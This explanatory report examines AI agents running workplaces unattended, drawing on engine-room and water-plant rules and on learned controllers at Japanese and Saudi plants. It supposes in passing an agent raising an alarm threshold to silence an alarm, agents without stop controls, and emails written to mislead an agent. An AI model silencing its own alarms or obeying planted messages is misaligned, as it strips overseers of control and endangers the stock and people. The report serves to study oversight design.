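# Letting AI run workplace operations unattended: precedents, trial periods, escalation and reporting

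## What does it mean to leave an AI in charge of a workplace overnight?

Unattended operation means running equipment or a process with no human present or watching, though someone remains on call. Ship engine rooms and water plants ran this way long before anyone proposed using AI, with machinery that followed fixed rules. The newer proposal is to have an AI system replace the night or weekend shift, provided it calls a human when it needs one and reports afterwards what it did.

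Industries define "unmanned" slightly differently. *Unmanned Air Gas Plants* (2022), the Asia Industrial Gases Association's (AIGA) guideline for plants that make gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, counts a plant as unmanned when nobody on site is qualified to respond to an emergency, either alone or under a qualified operator's direction. A plant can therefore be unmanned at 3 a.m. even if a tanker driver is on site. An earlier edition, *Unmanned Air Gas Plant* (2006), based the definition only on whether a site operator was present. The *Normally Unattended Facilities white paper* (2021), from the international association of oil and gas producers (IOGP), covers both facilities that run themselves and facilities that people run remotely, as long as nobody is typically on site.

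The oil and gas definition includes plants that someone watches all night from a control centre fifty miles away, which are not unattended in the strict sense. In strictly unattended operation, nobody is on duty either on site or in the control centre. AIGA separates remote control, where signals travel both ways, from remote monitoring, where they only come in from the plant. A document on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise reserves "remote operation" for active command from outside the site boundary.

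In an invented example, staff leave a refrigerated food store at 22:00 and return at 06:00. An AI agent runs the cooling overnight. It adjusts the compressors, which drive the refrigeration, and schedules defrosts, short warming cycles that melt ice off the cooling coils. The goods spoil after four hours without cooling. One engineer is asleep at home with a phone by the bed, and the agent must submit a written report in the morning.

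### Presence, approval and answerability

Having "a human in the loop" at the store could mean that someone is in the building, that someone must approve each action before it happens, or that someone is responsible for the result. The store can have one of these without another. The engineer could approve every compressor command from home through an app, with nobody in the building. A cleaner could be in the building all night with no training and no authority over the cooling. In both cases the owner, or whoever the owner names, is still responsible for the stock.

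Offshore engineers already distinguish between whether people are on site and who makes the decisions. *Reduced Manning on Offshore Facilities*, a white paper from the ship-classification society ABS, includes a table that divides control of a facility into monitoring, analysis, decision and action. On a remotely controlled facility with nobody aboard, machines may share the monitoring and analysis, but remote staff still decide and act.

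The clearest account of approval is causal. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human to a gate if the process needs their approval, and to a switch if they can step in but the process runs without them. An older ten-level scale of automation includes both arrangements: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. If the engineer overseeing a store falls asleep, the store does nothing new until morning at level 5, but at level 6 it carries on with whatever the agent proposed.

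A gate also protects less than one might hope, because a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls approval of each action impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch can protect better than a perfunctory gate, and they interpret the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires as this kind of switch. But their overseer must be able to monitor consciously and intervene, which a sleeping engineer can hardly do before the phone rings.

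People remain accountable for the operation in all of these arrangements. AIGA's 2006 edition required one designated person to take operational management responsibility for each unmanned plant, and allowed the same person to cover several plants. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, treating the level of autonomy an organisation allows as the level of accountability it is willing to assume, separate from the agent's capability. On this view, a store owner who drops the approval step takes on more responsibility for the outcome, whatever the agent's vendor promised.

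### What the machine can do that nobody listed

The store could run overnight on a thermostat and a defrost timer. This is fixed automation, in which designers specify every response in advance. AIGA's 2006 edition describes the industrial version, a control system that starts the unit, holds process variables close to set values, sends alarms, trips machinery and carries out a normal shutdown. An engineer can read the rules and work out how the system will respond to any sensor reading. Its weakness is that it has no planned response to situations the designers didn't anticipate.

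A learned controller is a program that adjusts a fixed set of valves, fans or set points using rules it learned in training. At the store, it might slow one compressor and start a defrost forty minutes early because that pattern worked well in its training data. No engineer wrote that rule, and perhaps none could state it. But because the set of things the controller can adjust is fixed, an engineer can still set a minimum and maximum for each.

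An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. It has no such closed list unless someone imposes one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to choose its own tools, make changes on a computer as well as talk, manage at least three tool calls without help, and work from under-specified instructions. With access to the store's email account, maintenance records and alarm settings, such a system could order a part, ask a supplier to hold back a delivery, or raise an alarm threshold so that the alarm stops. A good night manager might do the first two, but raising the threshold could lead to the loss of the stock.

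What an agent can do and how long it runs unsupervised are separate choices. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call the first agency and the second autonomy. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that has only a calculator and runs calculations in the background without supervision. One way to make an unattended night acceptable is therefore to give the agent fewer tools.

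It also matters whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a designer chooses whether a human must approve an action, but reversibility is a property of the action itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which people can roll back, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process. The store falls between these cases, because anyone can reverse a compressor setting in a minute but not the effect it has had on the food after four hours.

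### Five roles for the human

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation. It sorts agents into risk tiers partly using a newer scale by Feng and colleagues, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. The right-hand column applies those roles to the store.

| User's role | How the work divides | At the store |
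| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The engineer sets the compressors and asks the agent for a temperature trend |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over the agent's work at any time | The engineer runs the compressors and leaves the defrosts to the agent |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent drafts the night's schedule and asks which goods matter most |
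| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck, when it lacks a credential, or for sign-off on a consequential action | The agent phones before it takes a compressor out of service |
| Observer | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch | The engineer reads the log and can stop the agent |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, so the same agent could run the store at any of the five levels.

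At night, the human usually becomes an observer who sees events after a delay. An observer in the original scheme can follow the log as it grows and hit the off-switch, but the store's engineer doesn't see the log until 06:00. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight, because the reviewer can change how the system behaves the next night but can't stop a defrost that already ran at 03:00. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* studied a similar daytime arrangement, in which tutors reviewed records of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. Any poor answer had already reached the student by then, though that is much easier to correct than a cold room that has warmed up.

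Some decisions, such as stock orders and supplier emails, can wait in a queue until a manager reviews them in the morning, but most compressor commands cannot. If the agent drafts a stock order at 02:00 and it goes out only after the manager has read it at 06:00, the manager can still stop it. Baum and Laux class this as live supervision because their test is whether a human can intervene before the output takes effect.

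The engineer is more than an observer because the agent can phone. During the call the engineer becomes an approver, so the store sits somewhere between the last two rows of the table. But the agent has to recognise when to call. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, and a night without calls may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the agent missed a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. When the agent calls, the engineer would be helping to run the store while also checking how the agent runs it.

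Products at this end of the scale are already on sale. Among the 30 products in their index, Staufer and colleagues found six platforms on which a finished agent often operates between the consultant and observer levels. An event such as a new email or a database change triggers the agent, which then carries out the task with no human involved. Four products ran autonomously but had no documented way to stop the agent, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The index relies on public documentation and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, so those four products may have a stop control that it doesn't record. But a buyer could not have confirmed from the documents that they had one, which is the minimum an observer needs.

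### The same hazards with fewer people

A compressor can seize at any hour, but the time of day affects who notices and how soon anyone can act. During the day, somebody hears an odd noise or walks past a puddle. *Remote operations require a different design mindset*, a trade-press article in Control Global, notes that an alarm requiring an operator's response has different implications when the operator is off site. AIGA asks for a level of safety equivalent to that of a manned plant but warns that "human intervention cannot be assumed", so the equipment has to make up for the absence of staff. Power Magazine likewise concludes that a plant needs more built-in protection when its operators respond to alarms instead of watching.

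The store's goods spoil four hours after the cooling fails, so if it fails at 23:00 and nobody responds, they spoil at 03:00. The morning staff arrive at 06:00, too late to save the stock if the cooling failed before 02:00. If it fails at 04:00, they have two hours to find and fix the fault. When the store is staffed, nearly all of the four hours can go to the repair, but at night some of that time goes to phoning someone and waiting for them to drive in.

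The arrangements around the agent are meant to make up for this. The engineer is the standby operator, a named and qualified person who may be off site or asleep but must answer a call within a set time. Escalation means passing a decision or a fault to a human, and to a second human if the first does not answer. The store has only one engineer, so its escalation chain ends after one unanswered call. AIGA's 2006 edition already required plants with automated call-out to plan further steps in case a call went unanswered.

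If nobody answers, or the agent fails, the store needs a fallback state, a safe condition that it enters without help. An air gas plant can simply stop, and under AIGA's 2006 edition, the control system should shut the plant down when needed with no action from outside. Stopping the store's cooling would start the four-hour clock, so the better fallback is probably to return control to the thermostat and timer, which may waste electricity but keep the food cold. That covers a malfunctioning agent or a dead network link, but not a seized compressor.

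Other safeguards come before the first night alone. In a demonstration period, the agent runs the cooling while qualified staff stay on duty. In a challenge test, someone deliberately triggers a fault, such as cutting power to one compressor, to check whether alarms, shutdowns and people respond. At the store, the test should include checking whether the engineer answers the phone at 3 a.m. The owner also sets operating limits, which define what the agent may do without asking and under what conditions. Baum and Laux count limits like these as human control exercised in advance, provided that people later revise them in light of what the system did. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, recommends a similar practice for software agents, with a written contract before each run. The contract sets the goal, scope, permitted tools, stopping condition and budget, and states whom the agent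 should involve in which circumstances.

The reporting obligation, which comes in the morning, is the duty to record and disclose what the agent did, what went wrong and what it left undecided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that review after the fact needs a record of actions. The agent's own prose is a weak substitute. Osmani calls accepting the agent's summary in place of a proper review "summary substitution". At the store, the report should be accompanied by readings from a thermometer that the agent cannot write to.

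An organisation can promote an AI system by giving it more authority when the evidence about its work is good, and demote it by taking authority back when the evidence is bad. An energy-industry interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described promotion as a gradual process in which humans start in the loop and the organisation can "incrementally release the human" as confidence builds. Deciding how much evidence should count as good is harder. Demotion at the store could be as simple as returning the defrost schedule to the timer.

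## On what terms were machines first left to run with nobody watching?

By the 1960s, shipowners who had automated their engine rooms wanted fewer people on watch there, and in the United States the Coast Guard had to decide what evidence would justify the reduction. Water suppliers around the Great Lakes later raised a similar question with their public-health regulators. Both groups of officials let machinery run alone for part of each day on much the same terms. It had to have run reliably under supervision, and its alarms had to reach a qualified person who would come.

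All of this was fixed automation. Several of the terms depend on that, which limits how far they carry over to AI.

### What the people on watch did

A steam ship's engine room in the 1960s usually had three people on watch. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1969), a circular better known as NVIC 1-69, lists their jobs. A fireman looked after the boiler. An oiler recorded readings, patrolled the space and helped the engineer. A licensed engineer supervised the watch, worked the throttle and did minor maintenance. All three also detected fire, flooding and breakdowns through sight, sound, smell and "engineering judgement or intuition".

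Shipowners proposed to remove the engine crew in stages. A fully automatic boiler replaced the fireman. Moving the throttle control to the pilothouse and grouping the gauges and controls at one station in the machinery space replaced the oiler. To remove the engineer as well, the owner had to add an extensive alarm system, fire and flood detectors, and duplicate vital pumps that would start when the running ones failed. Some ships had begun automating before the circular appeared. *Machinery Space Automation and the History of Coast Guard Testing Requirements* (Guild and Peter, 2020) describes the Great Lakes steamer William G. Mather, whose boiler the Bailey Meter Company automated in 1964. The ship then won approval for a smaller watch.

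The International Maritime Organization, then called IMCO, defined a cargo ship's engine room as unattended when the watchkeeper is somewhere he can't see, smell, touch or hear trouble starting (*Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships*, 1971). An engineer in a control room counts as absent unless he has an effective view of the machinery and someone physically inspects it at reasonable intervals. This definition is broader than unattended operation in the strict sense, since the engineer may be on duty just behind a wall.

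Designers therefore needed a substitute for each sense. Someone walking past the bilge, the low space where leaked water collects, would notice it filling faster than usual. To replace that person, the U.S. Coast Guard asked for a water-level alarm that didn't depend on the bilge pump's own controls. It also asked for an alarm when the pump ran too often, because a growing leak may come before a major failure. IMCO recommended that bilge wells generally hold more than the normal drainage from the longest unattended period, which provided a margin without electronics.

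### How a ship earned an empty engine room

In 1969 the U.S. Coast Guard based a ship's final crew on a review of the plans for the equipment and its safety devices, a period of reliable operation, and a period of observation by the Coast Guard on board. The period of reliable operation started only after initial testing and debugging, so the plant's earlier performance, good or bad, didn't count. For an unattended engine room, the owner also needed a maintenance programme that would keep the plant as reliable as it had been in the trial.

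The circular gives no minimum length for the trial or the observation. The Coast Guard acknowledged that it had not yet set design standards for shock, vibration or endurance, and would develop them as experience grew. It could probably risk approving ships on such limited knowledge because it could reverse the decision. If equipment proved inadequate, the owner had to replace it or the ship's crew had to change to compensate.

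A ship with an unattended engine room still had to carry enough qualified people to run the plant by hand if the controls failed, make emergency repairs and carry out daily inspections. The Coast Guard expected the machinery to run alone for hours at a time, with maintenance staff in the engine room during normal working hours. IMCO also wanted enough crew on board to return to a manned engine room if any essential alarm or control failed.

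Fifteen years later, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery; Supplemental Guidance on* (1984) told inspectors that the 1969 circular was inadequate for many current ships, partly because it gave little guidance on diesel engines. The 1984 document added new rules from SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. One required every ship with a periodically unattended engine room to have documentary evidence that it was fit to operate that way.

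Binding American regulations followed in 1988 with *Vital System Automation*, part 62 of the shipping title of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is still in force with amendments. Section 62.50 requires a ship with a reduced engine-room crew to be as safe as the same ship with its whole plant under "fully attended direct manual supervision". The Coast Guard's acceptance depends on reliability in an initial trial period and on continuing reliability afterwards. If the local inspection officer judges the equipment unsafe or unreliable, even without an accident, the owner must repair or replace it, or the officer will change the crew to compensate. This is demotion in the sense of the previous section.

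Under section 15.715 of the same title, reproduced in FindLaw's *Automated vessels* (2025), the officer specifies a crew large enough to attend the machinery continuously until the system has proved reliable. The owner saves nothing on crew during this trial, but there are people on board to deal with a breakdown. The master remains responsible for deciding when the engine room needs a continuous watch, and can still order one after the system is approved.

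The U.S. Coast Guard now separates permission to leave the engine room empty from permission to carry fewer engineers, at least for ships that join the American flag under the Maritime Security Program (MSP). *MSP Process for Requesting Minimally Attended or Periodically Unattended (MAMS/PUMS) Endorsements* requires a ship to meet the automation and safety requirements and submit its test procedures. The local officer then adds an endorsement to its certificate of inspection. A ship that falls short can apply for an interim endorsement, but it must correct the gaps by its next qualifying dry-docking and keep a full engine-room crew until it does.

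An owner who also wants a smaller crew must complete a trial period under the terms of a separate circular, NVIC 01-13. The officer then reviews the machinery logs, alarm records and watch schedule, and may interview people about them. An inspector may still go to sea to observe, but only if the trial and review provide clear objective evidence for doing so. In 1969, on-board observation was a standing condition. The decision now relies more heavily on records, so gaps or errors in a log could do more damage than when an inspector stood beside the machinery.

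### What happens when nobody answers

The alarm chain in the U.S. Coast Guard's 1969 circular has two stages. When a monitored reading goes wrong, the engineering trouble alarm sounds and lights up at the control station in the engine room. On an unattended ship it also sounds in the engineers' quarters and lounges or on the bridge, depending on the machinery. An engineer must acknowledge it from the control station. If nobody does so within a reasonable time, the system sets off a second, "assistance-needed" alarm in the passageways and lounges of the engineers' quarters, which must be loud enough to hear in the cabins with the doors closed.

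It matters where an engineer has to acknowledge an alarm, because someone half awake can silence one at the bedside and go back to sleep. An engineer who has to walk to the control station to silence it is at least near the fault when it stops.

A loss of power to the first alarm also triggers the second, so the crew can't mistake a failed alarm system for a night without faults. The second alarm draws its power from the ship's general alarm supply. A break in an individual alarm circuit likewise triggers an alarm.

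Later rules were stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations replaces a "reasonable" delay with the time an engineer needs to reach the control centre from the machinery spaces or the living quarters, which a crew can measure. Many alarms may be sent only to the engineer on duty through a selector switch, but the switch must not have an "off" position. Alarms for fire, flooding, loss of power and calls for assistance cannot have a selector at all.

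Messages have to travel the other way as well. IMCO recommended that an officer who receives an alarm on the bridge should also be able to see that someone has accepted it and is attending to the fault. At the refrigerated food store from the previous section, the agent can tell that the engineer answered the phone, but it can't tell whether he set out for the store unless someone adds a signal from the site.

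### One night under these rules

The Military Sealift Command runs civilian-crewed ships for the US Navy, and several of its ship classes had engine rooms built to run unattended. In *Periodically Unattended Machinery Space Operation on MSC Ships* (2001), the command told chief engineers to make unattended running the normal condition of the ship and to use it as much as possible.

The unattended period normally ran from 17:00 to 08:00. Before it began, the crew tested the alarm circuits in the control room and on the bridge, inspected the machinery spaces, and checked the fuel, bilge and lubricating-oil levels. One duty engineer was on call until midnight and another until morning, and both had to have adequate rest. The duty engineer inspected the engine room at 23:00, so the longest gap between required inspections was nine hours.

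The master and chief engineer also agreed in advance on two time limits for responding to an alarm. If nobody acknowledged the alarm within the first, the officer on the bridge called the duty engineer. If the officer then heard nothing within the second, he called the chief engineer. This relied on someone being awake on the bridge all night at sea. In port or at anchor, when the bridge was empty, reports went through the watch at the gangway. Somebody on the ship was therefore always awake and had instructions about the unwatched engines, whereas the food store has nobody in that position.

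The instruction lists sixteen circumstances in which the engine room had to be manned. They include sailing within three nautical miles of the US coast, manoeuvring close to other ships and taking on fuel. Several concern the safeguards. Someone had to stay with the machinery if the fire detectors, the alarm in the duty engineer's cabin or the assistance alarm did not work. The last item covers any other situation the chief engineer thought unsuitable. A crew can check most of these operating limits before going to bed.

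Duty engineers could not disable vital alarms during unattended running, and they needed the chief engineer's approval to disable lesser ones or alter their time delays. These changes went into a separate logbook. Every alarm during the night went into the main engine-room log with the machinery affected, the time, the cause and the remedy, and the chief engineer examined this log every day. Once a week, the crew left an alarm unacknowledged to check that the assistance and dead-man alarms followed. A dead-man alarm goes off when a person working alone stops responding.

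### Water plants that stop themselves

Surface-water treatment plants, which filter and disinfect water from rivers or lakes, need full-time operators unless the regulator has approved an automation plan, according to the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012). The board brings together public-health officials from ten American states and Ontario, and people in the industry call its guidance the Ten States Standards. The board adopted its policy statement on unattended operation in 1997 and revised it in 2012. The guidance is a recommendation, and each state's own authority decides what to approve.

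The board saw that remote control and monitoring had made unattended plants feasible just as worries about microbes were making treatment goals stricter. It encouraged automation that helped operators do their work, but it wanted an engineering report before anyone designed a system to run a plant unattended. The report must identify every critical feature the control system will monitor, the alarms on each, and the conditions that would shut the plant down.

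The policy divides alarms into major and minor. The control system must be able to respond to a minor alarm by adjusting the process. On every major alarm, the plant must shut down automatically and may not restart itself. A person has to decide to restart it, though the policy doesn't require that person to be on site. The policy probably bans automatic restarts because a major alarm may mean that badly treated water is leaving the plant, and people can't see microbes in water. If the alarm clears without anyone finding the cause, the same fault could return.

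Stopping is safe only because the plant keeps a reserve of treated water. The policy calls for enough to meet demand during a shutdown and to give the disinfectant time to work. Without that reserve, the plant would have to cut off the supply or keep sending out water that might be unsafe.

Ships can't rely on stopping in the same way, because stopping the engine near rocks creates a new danger. The Code of Federal Regulations bars an automatic shutdown that would leave the ship without propulsion if limiting the machinery to a safe level would be enough. If the propulsion speed control fails, the preferred response is to hold the current speed. The U.S. Coast Guard's 1969 circular allowed an unattended boiler to relight itself once after all its flames had gone out, provided all the safety readings had first returned to normal. The alarm stayed on until an operator acknowledged it. The refrigerated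 store is more like the ship in how far it can rely on stopping.

The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's policy requires a certified operator to be on standby at all times, able to control the plant remotely and close enough to reach it in a reasonable time. The policy does not define "reasonable". A certified operator must visit at least once a day, and staff must check the communication and control systems at least once a week. The plant also needs intrusion alarms and protection against hackers, because outsiders can reach an empty building on a public road more easily than a ship's engine room at sea.

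Before running a plant unattended, the operator needs a plan for a demonstration period of six months or more, with a certified operator on duty. The demonstration must show that the procedures and the surveillance system work, as well as the equipment. Staff must run a challenge test on each critical component during the period, and the final plan must identify and address every problem and alarm that occurred. An alarm therefore doesn't fail the plant, but one that nobody can explain should hold up approval. How much six months without problems can prove is partly a statistical question, but a six-month trial on a river also can't cover all four seasons.

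Unless staff add a test for it, the demonstration also doesn't show whether a night alarm will reach somebody at home, as it must after approval. During the demonstration, the operator is in the building, awake and a few steps away, and could answer every alarm promptly for six months without anyone learning whether the night call works.

Challenge tests continue as part of normal maintenance once the plant is running unattended. For the equivalent tests on ships, the U.S. Coast Guard did not allow testers to imitate a fault by feeding in an artificial signal, misadjusting the equipment or rewiring it. An artificial signal may show that the alarm sounds, but it can bypass a sensor that stopped working months ago.

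### What the two sets of rules have in common

The table compares the main conditions. The engine-room column combines the Coast Guard's requirements with the Military Sealift Command's routine.

| Condition | Engine rooms | Water plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial under supervision | Initial trial period with enough crew for a continuous watch | At least six months with a certified operator on duty |
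| Review of the trial | Officer examines machinery logs and alarm records | Final plan identifies and addresses every problem and alarm |
| Person on call | Duty engineer on board | Certified operator within a reasonable response time |
| Action before anyone arrives | Standby machinery takes over; dangerous faults shut down the part affected | Plant shuts down on any major alarm; stored water meets demand |
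| Manual control | An independent alternative to the automatic controls | Manual operation of all equipment and processes |
| Regular human presence | Normal working hours, plus an inspection at 23:00 | At least one visit a day |
| Testing after approval | Weekly test of the second alarm; periodic tests of safety systems | Weekly check of communications and controls; routine challenge tests |

In both cases the automation covers a gap between human visits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the aim on ships is for systems to "act automatically until the crew can take action". Neither set of rules requires the machinery to diagnose a fault and choose a remedy that nobody planned, which would be much of an AI agent's job.

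The Coast Guard rules cover what happens to the permission if the equipment later proves unreliable, but none of the water policy's fifteen points deals with withdrawing an approval. State regulators may well have that power under other laws. For a new kind of controller with a short track record, it would be safer to write the terms of withdrawal into the approval itself.

### Known faults and unchanging logic

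Both sets of rules assume that engineers can list in advance the important ways the machinery can fail. For automation that replaces crew, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a written failure analysis of propulsion controls, safety controls and computer hardware, among other things. The analysis should cover the failures considered, their causes and effects, how the crew would detect them and what the crew could do instead. Designers also choose a failsafe state for each component, which is the position that does the least harm if the component fails. For example, a burner valve closes, while a cooling-water valve stays where it is or opens.

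A learned controller can meet part of this requirement, since engineers can choose a failsafe state for each valve, fan or set point it adjusts. It is harder to list when the learned rules will pick a poor setting within the permitted range. The analysis would cover what happens if a fan runs too slowly, but it might be little help in predicting when the controller would slow the fan down.

An AI agent with general software tools is further from meeting the requirement, because nobody can list every action it might take. Its failures may also set off no alarm. When a bilge pump stops, the rising water trips a float switch. If an agent misreads a maintenance record and cancels a repair, every reading may stay normal until the part breaks a week later. A ship's alarm chain starts with a listed condition, and a wrongly cancelled repair is unlikely to be on the list.

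Ships are protected partly by keeping alarms separate from the equipment they monitor. The flood alarm is independent of the pump controls, and the duty engineer can't turn off a vital alarm. Giving an AI agent access to the alarm settings would remove that separation, though denying it access is somewhat less convenient than having one system manage everything.

Approval also relies on the assumption that the system will keep behaving as it did in the trial. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids changes to the logic of a programmable control or alarm system after its verification tests unless the local inspection officer approves them. Without such a rule, an owner could pass the trial and then change the program before sailing.

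An AI agent can change in more ways than this rule anticipates. Its vendor may update the underlying model, its owner may edit its instructions, and it may keep notes that affect what it does on later nights. Even if none of these change, many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same fault at 03:00 on two nights may not get the same response. An owner could fix the model version and require approval for any update, perhaps with a fresh trial, but that would not deal with new inputs. A boiler controller reads pressures and water levels, which stay within a known range. An agent that reads email will continue to receive messages unlike any in its trial, including some that strangers wrote to mislead it.

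Under Part 62, the Coast Guard accepts a substitute for its requirements if the substitute is equally safe and reliable. The applicant must show this partly by comparing failure analyses of the two designs. Someone could apparently propose an AI agent for an unattended engine room this way, but they would first have to write a failure analysis for the agent that an inspector could compare with the one for an ordinary control system.

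## Which industrial plants have been handed to a learned controller, and how was it done?

A learned controller has run two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022, and several more now operate at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Google gave one direct control of the cooling in several data centres in 2018, and a successor ran for three months at each of two large building sites. No published account describes a plant running with nobody watching. Most accounts come from the companies that built or bought the controllers, so readers should treat the reported savings with some caution.

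### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives the state of the plant as a list of sensor readings, takes an action such as opening a valve slightly, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many trials it arrives at a policy, a rule for choosing actions from readings, that earns a high total reward. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, made the reward for each five minutes the energy a cooling plant used, with a minus sign in front. The general aim is to maximise the expected value of

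Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In practice they weighted the next fifteen minutes equally and ignored everything after that. A reward that counts only energy would favour switching the cooling off, so the designers also set limits on temperatures and equipment that the policy has to respect.

A program makes mistakes while it learns, and in a chemical plant a mistake can ruin the product or hurt someone. Designers can avoid most of this harm by training the program on a simulator. Without a simulator, they have to use operating records and let the program learn on the real plant within tight limits.

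### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column in Yokkaichi, Japan, separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The chemical company JSR owned the column until April 2022, when it sold the business to the ENEOS group. The business then became ENEOS Materials. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

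Staff had tried to automate the two valves with PID control and advanced process control, but neither worked. PID control, the usual method, corrects a valve according to the gap between a reading and its target. Advanced process control is more elaborate and predicts the process with a mathematical model. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The article covers a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. He said the company had looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions, and kept conventional control where it worked.

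The control-systems company Yokogawa supplied the learning algorithm, FKDPP, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The AI controlled only those two valves, although Yokogawa (2022) announced that it had autonomously controlled "a chemical plant". It set the valve positions itself, whereas a more cautious design would have passed targets to a conventional controller.

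The project began in August 2020, and the handover went through four stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the algorithm learned to control the simulated column.
2. They checked the resulting model against past operating data, including how it behaved when problems had occurred, and against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the model went back for more training.
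3. For six months, operators reviewed the settings that the model proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's main control system.
4. The model then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off.

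In Baum and Laux's terms, the operators were a gate for six months and then became a switch.

The first run under direct control lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Yokogawa's summary of the test says that "only monitoring was needed", which implies that someone was still monitoring the plant. A staff member interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* remembered operators calling his mobile several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

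Those calls are probably the most useful detail in the record for anyone who wants to run a plant unattended. The operators could see the controller doing something strange, could have stopped it, and had someone to ask. The behavior turned out to be harmless. Had the control room been empty, no one would have called about strange behavior, harmful or not, unless it also tripped an alarm.

Thirty-five days without problems provide little evidence about rare faults. The companies put the controller back into service after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had run the column for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. On 30 March, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it.

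The company's accounts differ on what ran during that year. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. The interview article describes a new, more stable version that drew on what the first had done and started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if the April version was new, the 35-day run and the year-long run tested different controllers. On a ship, US Coast Guard rules would have required an inspector's approval for such a change.

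### The 40% figure

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials say that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% applies to one task on one column. The plant's total steam use must have fallen by much less.

The announcement gives no tonnages and no indication of whether the comparison allowed for differences in weather or output. It also doesn't show how a better conventional controller would have performed, although the staff's failed attempts suggest that one was hard to build. All these figures come from the supplier and its customer. Press coverage such as JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* repeated the 2022 announcement without adding any independent measurement.

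The better evidence is that the customer kept using the controller. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Sakura said it had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference, and a customer speaking at a supplier's event is unlikely to dwell on failures. Still, the plant would presumably have gone back to manual control if the column had kept producing bad batches.

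The technique is now an ordinary product. Yokogawa's Japanese-language announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), says the company has built AI functions into its CENTUM control system as standard, with sales starting on 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the control function uses the same algorithm and that operators follow it from their usual station. AI agents wrote that summary and no human read it before publication, so it is a weak source for the details. A buyer would still have to repeat the simulation and the months of supervised use at its own plant.

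### A gas plant, and a company that stopped at advice

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers, which it calls "autonomous control AI agents", were working at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. They use the same algorithm as the controller at Yokkaichi, and they run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas by washing it with an amine solvent.

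The handover method was also similar. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them one subsection at a time, and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact. In preliminary results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Operators reported far fewer manual interventions, so they were still present and sometimes intervened.

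Other companies still leave changes to human operators. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, said in November 2026 that it was using AI-based models in live operations at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the models recommend operating conditions, which operators review before changing anything. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the model in late 2024.

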